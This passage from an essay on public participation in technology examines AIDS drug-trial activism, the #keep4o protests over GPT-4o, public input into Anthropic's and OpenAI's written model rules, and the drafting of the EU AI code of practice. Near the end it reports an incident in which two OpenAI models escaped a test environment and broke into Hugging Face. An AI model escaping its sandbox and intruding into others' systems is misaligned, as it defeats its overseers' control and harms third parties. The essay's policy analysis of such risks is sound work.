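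AIDS patients had also demanded something that officials thought might hurt them. In their case, trials produced results that could change the minds of both activists and officials. People arguing over GPT-4o had much less evidence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, which appeared after the retirement, reports no known earlier published study that measured whether the newer models were colder.

### Why late change was possible

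In terms of the p·B − C example, C was low for both groups, and both had a good idea of what to change. OpenAI still had the old model and could offer it again almost immediately. Changing the trial rules took years of argument, but nobody had to rebuild a factory. Patients and users also knew from experience what was wrong, while people at the workshops on lab-on-a-chip devices could only guess. The activists came late to the system for testing drugs, but most of the AIDS drugs it tested were still new, so a new rule could affect nearly all of them.

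The two groups differed more in how well they could defend what they had won. AIDS activists could build on the gay movement's organisations, money and political experience. They won committee seats and rules that applied to future drugs as well as the current one. ChatGPT users had a hashtag and, in some cases, a subscription they could cancel. They got six more months with the model and about two weeks' notice the second time it was retired. They gained no say in when models are retired, and any formal consultation on model behaviour was a separate process.

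Both groups tried to get around the people in charge. By late 1991, as many as 10,000 Americans may have been taking ddC from unofficial "buyers clubs", since underground laboratories could make it cheaply from common chemicals. This put pressure on the FDA to approve the drug. In February 2026, some ChatGPT users were building their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. These users could only imitate its manner, because only OpenAI had the model.

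### What came too late, and who was missing

Faster approval could not help patients if there were few good drugs to approve. By 1990 ACT UP's New York chapter thought the main delay now lay between the laboratory and the first tests in people. One promising type of drug, which blocked a viral protein called tat, depended on a single company, Hoffman-LaRoche. The company postponed its first trial in 1991 for reasons it did not explain, and activists' seats on federal committees gave them no power over that decision. (The drug later turned out not to work at the dose tested.)

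So the activists tried to get involved earlier. In 1992 Harrington and a colleague, Gregg Gonsalves, read every grant the NIH had made for AIDS research and published a plan for organising the work better. Senator Edward Kennedy used it as the basis for an amendment to strengthen the NIH's Office of AIDS Research. But the two admitted that their expertise in trials had come from "lived experience", and that most activists had nothing similar to offer in basic biology. This is a problem for advocates of early involvement, because the activists knew less about the early decisions than about the later ones they had already influenced.

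The activists were also a narrow group. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP's New York chapter, 80% were men and 78% were white. Government documents obtained by the *Los Angeles Times* in 1989 showed that Black and Latino people made up 42% of adult AIDS patients but only 20% of participants in the federal trials. Activists campaigned to open trials to everyone affected, yet women in ACT UP had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with officials whom the men saw routinely. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, said later that she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists.

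It is even less clear whom the #keep4o campaign represented. Wu collected 61,846 posts, all with the hashtag, so they show what the campaigners wanted but not how common their view was. Users who depended on GPT-4o and wanted to stop, or relatives worried about them, had little reason to post under a slogan that called for keeping it.

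## Public input into the written rules of AI models

The people who posted under #keep4o were self-selected. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had tried to hear from a more representative group. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it recruited about 1,000 American adults, had them write and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI compared the preferences of about 1,000 people around the world with the rules it had written for its own models.

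Many companies build products on the same general-purpose model, so changing its rules can affect all of those products. A developer can also revise the rules for each new model, after people have seen how earlier ones behaved. In principle, this avoids much of the Collingridge dilemma.

### How a written principle changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, refuse some requests and adopt a certain manner. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, without needing written criteria for which is better, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer those people prefer.

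Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many of these human judgements with a list of written principles called a constitution. The model first drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, then learns from the rewritten versions. In the next stage it produces two answers to the same prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits an instruction such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many thousands of these choices train a scoring system, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. A principle therefore affects the chatbot only if it changes enough of the training examples.

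OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people. Staff use it to decide what to train and test for, but they teach different kinds of behaviour in different ways. Editing the Model Spec changes a model only if somebody also changes the training.

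### How votes became a constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the Anthropic experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population in age, gender, income and region, but could not match it on race. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the affected community.

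Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Unlike the panels in the US citizens' forum, they did not discuss the statements with each other or question experts.

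The researchers then removed statements that were duplicated, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything in 2023, and changing its constitution could not give it one. AI agents can now send emails and fill in web forms, so whether they should report illegal activity has become an important question.

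To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group supported a statement, about 88% of all participants would support it, but its score would be 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.69, below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and qualify, despite being slightly less popular overall.

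The voting patterns revealed two groups of participants, and the scoring stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. This was stricter than a simple majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the scoring protected only those two groups. People who share a particular need and are spread across both, such as blind users, still count only in proportion to their numbers.

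The researchers set the cut-off at the 95 highest-scoring public statements because Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to the model. This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's version, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

The public constitution and Anthropic's shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour.

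Participants rarely disagreed much. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. This is partly because they voted on each statement separately, and almost anyone can support both honesty and kindness. People are more likely to disagree about what a chatbot should do when an honest answer would be unkind. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts to the model, and acknowledge that choosing between principles will need much more human input.

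### Two models with different constitutions

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution, using the same data, settings and random seeds. Comparing the two models shows the effect of the public's input more clearly than was possible in any of the earlier cases.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
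| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The two models were about equally capable. The ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. So people found the model with Anthropic's constitution very slightly less harmful, and the difference was only just statistically significant. (The results table in the paper labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding, but the text treats it as harmlessness.)

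The bias test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model showed less bias, particularly on disability, which fits its constitution. But the two constitutions differed in wording as well as values. Anthropic's used "harmless" six times, while the researchers had removed repetition from the public's. This editing, or the public constitution's more positive wording, might account for some of the reduction in bias. Training a third model on Anthropic's principles after the same editing would have helped to separate these explanations.

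The models also answered some questions differently. When asked if the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public model seems to have declined more often to give political opinions. Both behaviors are consistent with a constitution that stresses objectivity.

The experiment reached level 3, a changed design, but only in a research model. Participants may have expected more. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

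### What reached Claude

In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic states that it added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. This is a level 3 change in a model that the public could use, and its source is unusually clear. But the principle was one of 75, and Anthropic chose which one to take. The card does not report a separate test of the principle's effect, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it made Claude 3 treat disabled people better.

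In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains how it wants Claude to behave and why. The old list had included a principle from the public about respecting disabled people, which fits easily with the new document's general commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it did not describe any new public vote or survey, or credit the 2023 participants with any part of the text.

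Public input into Claude's rules is therefore better documented for 2024 than for 2026. Anthropic rewrote its own document, as it was always free to do. The list did not lose out to a competitor, unlike UTOPIA's software.

### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for ways to involve the public in deciding how AI should behave, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried video discussions, online deliberation and methods for summarising what a large group believes. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not be binding. In January 2024 it announced a new team to develop the ideas further, but it published no list of rules that the grants had changed. The grants fit best at level 1, learning.

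In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to consider much broader public input and that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August it published its first attempt to turn public preferences into changes to the Model Spec.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them living in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably differ, ranked four possible responses to each and gave reasons. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had written or generated all the options beforehand, so participants could not raise a subject that the company had left out.

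OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time, but a random ranking would agree about half the time if the figure counts pairs of responses, as OpenAI's discussion of the study's limits suggests. OpenAI had also trained the ranker on data about human preferences, which may explain part of the agreement. Running the ranker without the Model Spec would have shown how much the text contributed.

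Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The Polis participants had agreed about nearly everything, but they were voting on general principles. Specific examples better revealed where people disagree with a company's rules, although OpenAI's participants also judged each example without weighing it against other aims.

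Turning the rankings into proposals took more judgement. OpenAI tried an automated method, in which a reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with the participants. OpenAI also had a researcher read the responses and suggest changes. In one conversation, the researcher realised that people would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, but did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

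OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the outcome of three proposals:

| What participants supported | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience | Adopted, as a clarification | The new wording covers any politician, party or campaign, if the content is for a broad audience and does not exploit a particular group |
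| More political content tailored to its audience | Refused | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needs more research and product work on safeguards |

OwnYourAI calls the first of these "one of the adopted changes", so there may have been others. But none of the three changed a position OpenAI already held. The old wording already allowed general political persuasion. OpenAI had also intended to allow erotica for adults at some point, so it agreed with the participants in principle and kept control of the timing. The participants did want a different rule on tailored political content, and OpenAI refused.

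If OpenAI adopted the new wording as planned, the exercise reached level 3, because it changed a rule that governs design. However, the change was small, and no one tested whether models behaved differently afterwards. Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, included a careful comparison of two models but was much less connected to the product.

### The rules in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that public feedback had led to many changes in the Model Spec since 2024. It listed feedback forms, published criticism and its efforts to gather democratic input as sources, but did not link specific changes to any of them. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text.

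In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the changes fairly fully and links none of them to public input. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck. There is no sign, however, that a representative group helped to choose the values.

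OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, and wants models to adapt to each person's preferences. This might have suited some of the users who protested over GPT-4o. But Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that OpenAI had also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which in his view were never just matters of style. He also found that the order of authority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users was essentially unchanged.

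Microsoft asked for comments at an earlier stage. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published a 37-page draft code of conduct, which it plans to use in developing its models from 2027. Microsoft wants feedback on the principles, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). People can therefore respond before Microsoft trains those models, but an open invitation tends to attract those who already follow AI policy. It is too soon to know what their comments will change.

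Developers in several countries now publish written rules for their AI models. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. Each company also writes its own rules. None of these public input exercises comes close to level 4, a changed trajectory.

### From the rules to the model's behaviour

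Even if the public gets a rule changed, the model's behavior may not change. Huang and colleagues compared their two models' general behavior but had no direct way to measure whether either followed its constitution. As of early 2025, researchers still had to investigate how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle (*C3AI*, 2025).

A written principle may fail to change a model's behavior for several reasons. Huang and colleagues used the same harmful prompts to train both models, and suggest that prompts chosen to suit the public's principles might have worked better. A rule about helping disabled people will have little effect if hardly any of the training conversations involve disabled people. OpenAI says that training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong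 reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

OpenAI now publishes tests of how well its models comply with each part of the Model Spec. It says compliance has improved over time, but notes that the comparison is slightly unfair to older models because it judges them by newer rules. When it released the October 2026 version, it said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

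One response is to collect public input on how models behave as well as on their rules. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, argues that decision makers seldom listen to people's experiences with AI but do pay attention to evaluations. Tests built from those experiences might therefore have more influence than the same complaints made individually. They could also show when a model does not follow a rule the public supported. But a developer would still have to decide to act on the results.

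### Why the companies keep the final say

OpenAI began its announcement of the 2025 survey by saying that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But the company chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI still writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries. OpenAI has given several reasons for this.

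The best reason to limit public input is that some harms can't be seen in a single conversation. Someone who ranks four versions of a political message can tell which is most useful, but not what would happen if a campaign sent a different version to each of ten million voters. OpenAI's reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions, and whether a proposal was practical. The company is least willing to change the rules with the highest authority, which users and developers cannot override. These include the limits meant to prevent catastrophes, and a survey that shows each participant a few prompts would be a poor way to revise them.

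Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when the parties who instruct Claude disagree about safety. The document bases this on current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, and not on any special wisdom on the company's part.

These are good reasons for a company to be able to refuse a dangerous proposal. They are much weaker reasons for it to choose all the questions, or to drop a publicly supported rule without explanation. EPSRC also kept the final decision on the balloon test, but its panel had set written conditions first. Participants in either company's exercise had no comparable way to hold the company to anything.

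OpenAI also relies on individual choice. Most of the Model Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can change, and the company worries that training models to follow its own view of what is good for society would settle moral questions for everyone. Letting people choose works well for tone or length, where one person's choice has little effect on anyone else. But it doesn't help people affected by what someone else asks a model to do, such as the target of a fake review or a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to screen applications. They can't change the settings and may not know a model was involved.

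## Drafting the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, binds the companies that make general-purpose models. This may protect people who never use a model themselves, such as a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with a chatbot. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the rules for these models are rather vague because legislators added the models to the Act late. Thirteen independent experts then wrote a code of practice to fill in the details, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published three drafts before the final text of July 2025 and explained many of their changes, so it is unusually easy to see who got what they asked for.

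### What the Act requires and what the code adds

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information about the model to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

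The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

The Act doesn't settle which risks a developer has to examine, how much testing is enough or who should do it. The code covers these questions in its chapter on safety and security, and also has shorter chapters on transparency and copyright. Signing is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it obeys the Act. In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the official position that the code helps companies meet existing obligations "without creating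 new ones", though several companies disagreed.

### Three drafts in four months

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of the four working groups for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests at stake. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. The participants included model developers, small companies, academics, safety experts, rights holders, campaign groups and representatives of EU governments.

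An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) in November 2024 and took comments until 28 November. They received 354 responses and had three weeks to deal with them before publishing the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) on 19 December. In it, they admitted that time had been short and warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they hadn't reached them yet. Participants had until 15 January to reply. A third draft followed on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The final text appeared on 10 July, more than two months late.

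Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024 (Lacourt, 2024, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and the chairs listed its results among the material for the November draft. Developers could therefore discuss the rules with the chairs before there was a draft to comment on.

The table follows two provisions through the four versions.

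| Version | Discrimination and other fundamental rights | Outside evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination is one of six risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | "Sufficient" independent testing |
| December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination is one of five such risks | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
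| March 2025 | Moved to an optional list | Required, and harder to avoid |
| July 2025 | Not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must consider fundamental rights when looking for others | Required, with two exemptions |

### Outside evaluation

In November the chairs proposed outside audits of a kind that, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out, the Act does not provide for. One of the Act's recitals, which are passages that explain how to read the law, lets developers use internal or external testing as appropriate.

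In December the chairs reported that developers had argued that there were few established evaluators, that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could turn into a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing, some of them under stricter rules than in November. The chairs moved most of the way towards the developers' position by adding the two conditions in the table. A developer that met a condition but could find no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement.

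The March draft reversed some of this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exclude themselves from outside assessment. The tech industry disliked them. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional. The code would encourage it only if the model added risk, the developer lacked expertise and qualified assessors were available. In December, either added risk or a lack of expertise had been enough. Under the industry's wording, a leading laboratory with a strong internal team would never be encouraged to seek outside assessment, however dangerous its model.

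The final text did not give the industry what it wanted on outside evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the section on these evaluators has two exemptions. One covers models at least as safe as a suitable earlier model, and the other covers developers that have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A frontier developer will struggle to argue that a much more capable model is no riskier than an older one. The exemption for failed searches may matter more, because the access and money developers offer evaluators influence how many there are.

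Campaigners and other supporters of outside testing probably helped keep it in the code, although the chairs had proposed it before anyone commented on a draft. Without these supporters' comments, the chairs would have heard mainly objections.

Whistleblower protection fared less well. The December draft spelled out what a company must do when an employee reports a problem, such as acknowledging the report within seven days. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that the March draft seemed to have cut back these protections. But most of the duties came from an existing EU directive, so removing them from the code did not abolish them.

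### Fundamental rights

The dispute over discrimination centred on one sentence of the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The same sentence counts negative effects on fundamental rights among the harms that can make a risk systemic, so each side could quote the Act in its favour.

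In March the chairs gave more weight to the words about capabilities. On this reading, a risk doesn't count if less advanced models would also pose it. The chairs also wrote that risks to rights were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the EU's data protection and online platform rules.

The digital rights group CDT answered in detail. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that these other laws leave gaps:

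- A product built on a risky model may fall outside the Act's rules for high-risk products altogether.
- If the rules do apply, the product's maker has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. It usually can't redesign the model underneath.
- The platform law's risk assessments apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

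CDT also challenged the chairs' reading of the Act on its own terms. It cited research finding that larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. This shows that discrimination and capability can be connected, though one study of one dialect can't show that discrimination generally grows with capability. The point about product makers is even stronger. If a tenant-screening service discriminates because of the model it uses, the model's developer is best placed to fix the problem.

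The stronger rule on outside evaluation did little to make up for the change because, as CDT noted, assessors only had to examine the risks that the developer had identified.

In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, campaigners inside the process also objected that the March draft had made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary too. The industry paper, by contrast, proposed that the chairs also take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list, arguing that it depends on how a product uses the model.

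Neither side got what it wanted in July. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to that list. Signatories must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but a developer that considers discrimination and decides it isn't systemic may have to do little more about it.

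It is unclear whether company lobbying caused the change in March. The industry paper's argument about manipulation resembles the chairs' argument about discrimination, but the paper is a response to the March draft, so it can't have influenced that draft. The legal argument was already developing in December, when the chairs listed a link to high-impact capabilities among their criteria for choosing risks. But the chairs read the Act narrowly on discrimination and broadly on outside evaluation, so the wording of the law can't fully explain the result. The chairs' own views about which risks matter most may have played a part.

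### Complaints about access and overreach

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on interviews and lobby papers. They found that tech companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and more access to the drafting, while most participants gave feedback through plenary sessions and workshops (Euronews, 2025). In June the groups complained to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest among consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Later that month, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

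Rights holders had a direct stake because developers train models on their work. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Fifteen rights holders' organisations had already warned in January that the draft contradicted copyright law. In March, a trade group for news publishers told Euronews (2025) that the problem remained. The group argued that the law requires companies to have lawful access to what they use, so a promise of "best efforts" was not enough.

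Some outsiders were unhappy with the process, but the European consumer organisation BEUC, which had taken part since September 2024, praised the openness of the drafting in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

The chairs replied in successive drafts that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) added that the chairs planned extra workshops for campaign groups and for companies that build on the models. This was sensible, but it came when only one round of drafting was left. The Act itself also treats developers and civil society differently. It lets the AI Office invite developers to participate in drafting a code, and says that civil society and others may "support the process".

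Developers know things about their models and tests that nobody else does, which is a good argument for holding some separate meetings with them. But it doesn't justify giving a few companies a private hearing at the end, when other participants could no longer respond. More access also doesn't prove more influence. Successive versions of the code are better evidence, and their provisions on outside evaluation show that the companies gained a lot in December and then lost part of it.

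The companies, for their part, complained that the code went beyond the law. Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). The industry paper gave examples from March, including duties to report near-misses as well as confirmed incidents, to test models in languages the developer did not claim to support, and to staff evaluation teams with people holding particular qualifications. The US government also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code.

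The companies were right that the Act leaves outside evaluation up to developers. But the Act also requires testing that reflects "the state of the art", and somebody had to decide what that meant. The Commission's answer that the code creates no new obligations is correct in law but less convincing in practice, since a company that doesn't sign has to find another way to satisfy the same regulator.

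### Signatures and enforcement

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral had committed to signing the code, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that Amazon also signed. Meta still has to obey the AI Act even though it refused to sign the code.

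The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

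On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the requests as less simple than their title suggested. The office has also opened separate complaints channels for the public, companies that build on the models, and whistleblowers. The rejected tenant can now complain to a regulator with power over the developer, an option no company's survey offered.

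The office's capacity may be the weak point. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The drafting reached level 3 on the scale of outcomes, because participants' comments changed a rule that governs how developers test and release their models. Unlike a company's own policy, the rule covers several of the largest developers at once. But there is no well-documented case so far of a developer changing a model, or its testing, because of the code. Such a change would be hard to identify. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the March draft drew largely on what companies were already doing, so signatories may have been able to comply without doing much differently. Comparing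 their tests from before and after July 2025 would help, particularly if someone outside the companies did it.

### Late for chatbots, early for agents

The drafting began almost two years after ChatGPT launched, and this timing helped the chairs in some ways. They could draw on published safety policies, existing tests and known failures, none of which a panel in 2020 would have had. Two of their criteria in December were that developers or researchers had already shown they could assess some aspect of a risk, and that methods for assessing it existed or could reasonably be developed.

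These criteria make the rules workable, but they also favour risks that the industry had already chosen to study, because a danger that nobody has measured looks less suitable for regulation. In this way, entrenchment can affect rules as well as machines.

The late start hurt rights holders most. Developers had already trained widely used models on enormous amounts of text, and a better copyright policy can do much more about future models than about those. The late start explains less about the dispute over discrimination. By 2025 campaigners had published research, a detailed legal argument and a specific proposed change, so they knew enough to intervene, but they did not have the power to decide.

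The code came early for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In December 2024, the chairs wrote that models used in agents might need additional measures. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The chairs had foreseen the general problem, since the drafts had already named loss of control as a systemic risk and called for companies to report serious incidents. But the AI Office could not enforce the reporting rules until August 2026.

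## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The quality of the arguments doesn't explain who got their way in these cases. Campaigners with a detailed legal argument failed to keep discrimination on the European code's compulsory list, while islanders' informal remarks led biologists to search at length for native mouse genes.

The table compares the nine cases on features that might explain their outcomes. The US laboratory studies and the US citizens' forum have separate rows because they ended differently. The AIDS patients and the ChatGPT users have separate rows for the same reason. The last column rates the evidence that participation caused the result.

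| Case | Stage of development | Who took part | Affected people present? | Link to a decision | Power to refuse | Highest level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lab-on-a-chip workshops | Research, few products | Scientists, firms, insurers, health professionals | No patients | None | None | 1 | Fair |
| US laboratory studies | Research | Laboratory scientists, visiting social scientists | No | Scientists' everyday choices | None | 2, mostly small changes | Fair |
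| US citizens' forum | Research | 74 lay people | As possible future users | None | None | 1 | Fair |
| British research funder | Before and during research | Lay people, an expert panel | Partly | A funding call and a held-back grant | The funder could withhold money | 2 | Good for the balloon, fair for the call |
| Scandinavian computing | Entering workplaces | Unions, researchers | Yes | Company agreements, a national law | Bargaining, but no veto | 3 | Fair for the law, weak for workplaces |
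| Danish wind power | Early sales | Turbine owners, self-builders, state engineers | Owners, but not neighbours as such | State approval of designs | Buyers and the state could reject a turbine | 4, as one cause among several | Fair |
| Tick-resistant mice | Before any experiments | Island residents | Yes | Whether and how to begin | A promise from the scientists | 2 | Fair |
| AIDS drug trials | Old trial rules, new drugs | Patients and activists | Yes, but mostly white men | Trial plans, drug approvals | Patients could stay out of trials | 3 | Good for access to drugs, fair for approval |
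| GPT-4o's return | In use for over a year | Protesting users | Yes, but self-selected | The model's retirement | Users could cancel subscriptions | A reversed withdrawal, closest to 2 | Good for the reversal, weak for later models |
| Written rules of AI models | Revised for new models | Samples of about 1,000 people | Partly | The company chose what to adopt | None | 3, small changes | Good for a research model, weak for products |
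| European code of practice | Late for chatbots, early for agents | Developers, campaigners, rights holders, academics | Through organisations | A text due for publication | Companies could decline to sign | 3 | Good for the text, none for the models |

These eleven cases are not a random sample and are too few for statistics, but they are enough to rule out some simple explanations.

### Early timing

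Early involvement ranks low in the table. Five exercises began while the technology was still mostly research: the Dutch workshops, the US laboratory studies, the citizens' forum, the British funder's consultations and the mouse project. None of them got past level 2. Of the six that began later, all except the ChatGPT users reached level 3 or higher.

This doesn't show that later involvement is better. A research project often has no design to change yet, so it may be unable to reach level 3, though the mouse project still could. We are also more likely to hear about late cases if they succeeded. Historians have written about the AIDS movement, but they probably wouldn't have written about a group of patients who protested for a year and got nothing.

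Several of the late successes were also early in one respect. The AIDS activists' new rules applied mostly to new drugs, and Danish blade makers adopted the backup brake before the companies that came to dominate the industry were selling turbines in large numbers. In both cases the technology was not yet fully entrenched, because a new round of products was about to start. That timing seems to matter more than the technology's age.

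Research on software is consistent with this. Bano and Zowghi (2014), in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, looked for the stage of a project at which involving users works best. They found no study that had properly compared the stages and no convincing evidence for any of them, though many writers recommend the beginning, when developers work out what the system must do.

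### A decision to influence

A link to a decision fits the table much better. The Dutch workshops and the citizens' forum had no such link, and they are the only two cases at level 1. If the two level 1 results were assigned to rows at random, they would fall on those two about once in 55 tries. That figure overstates the support for the explanation, because anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended. The explanation is also partly circular, since level 2 requires a changed decision and an exercise with no link to a decision could hardly reach it.

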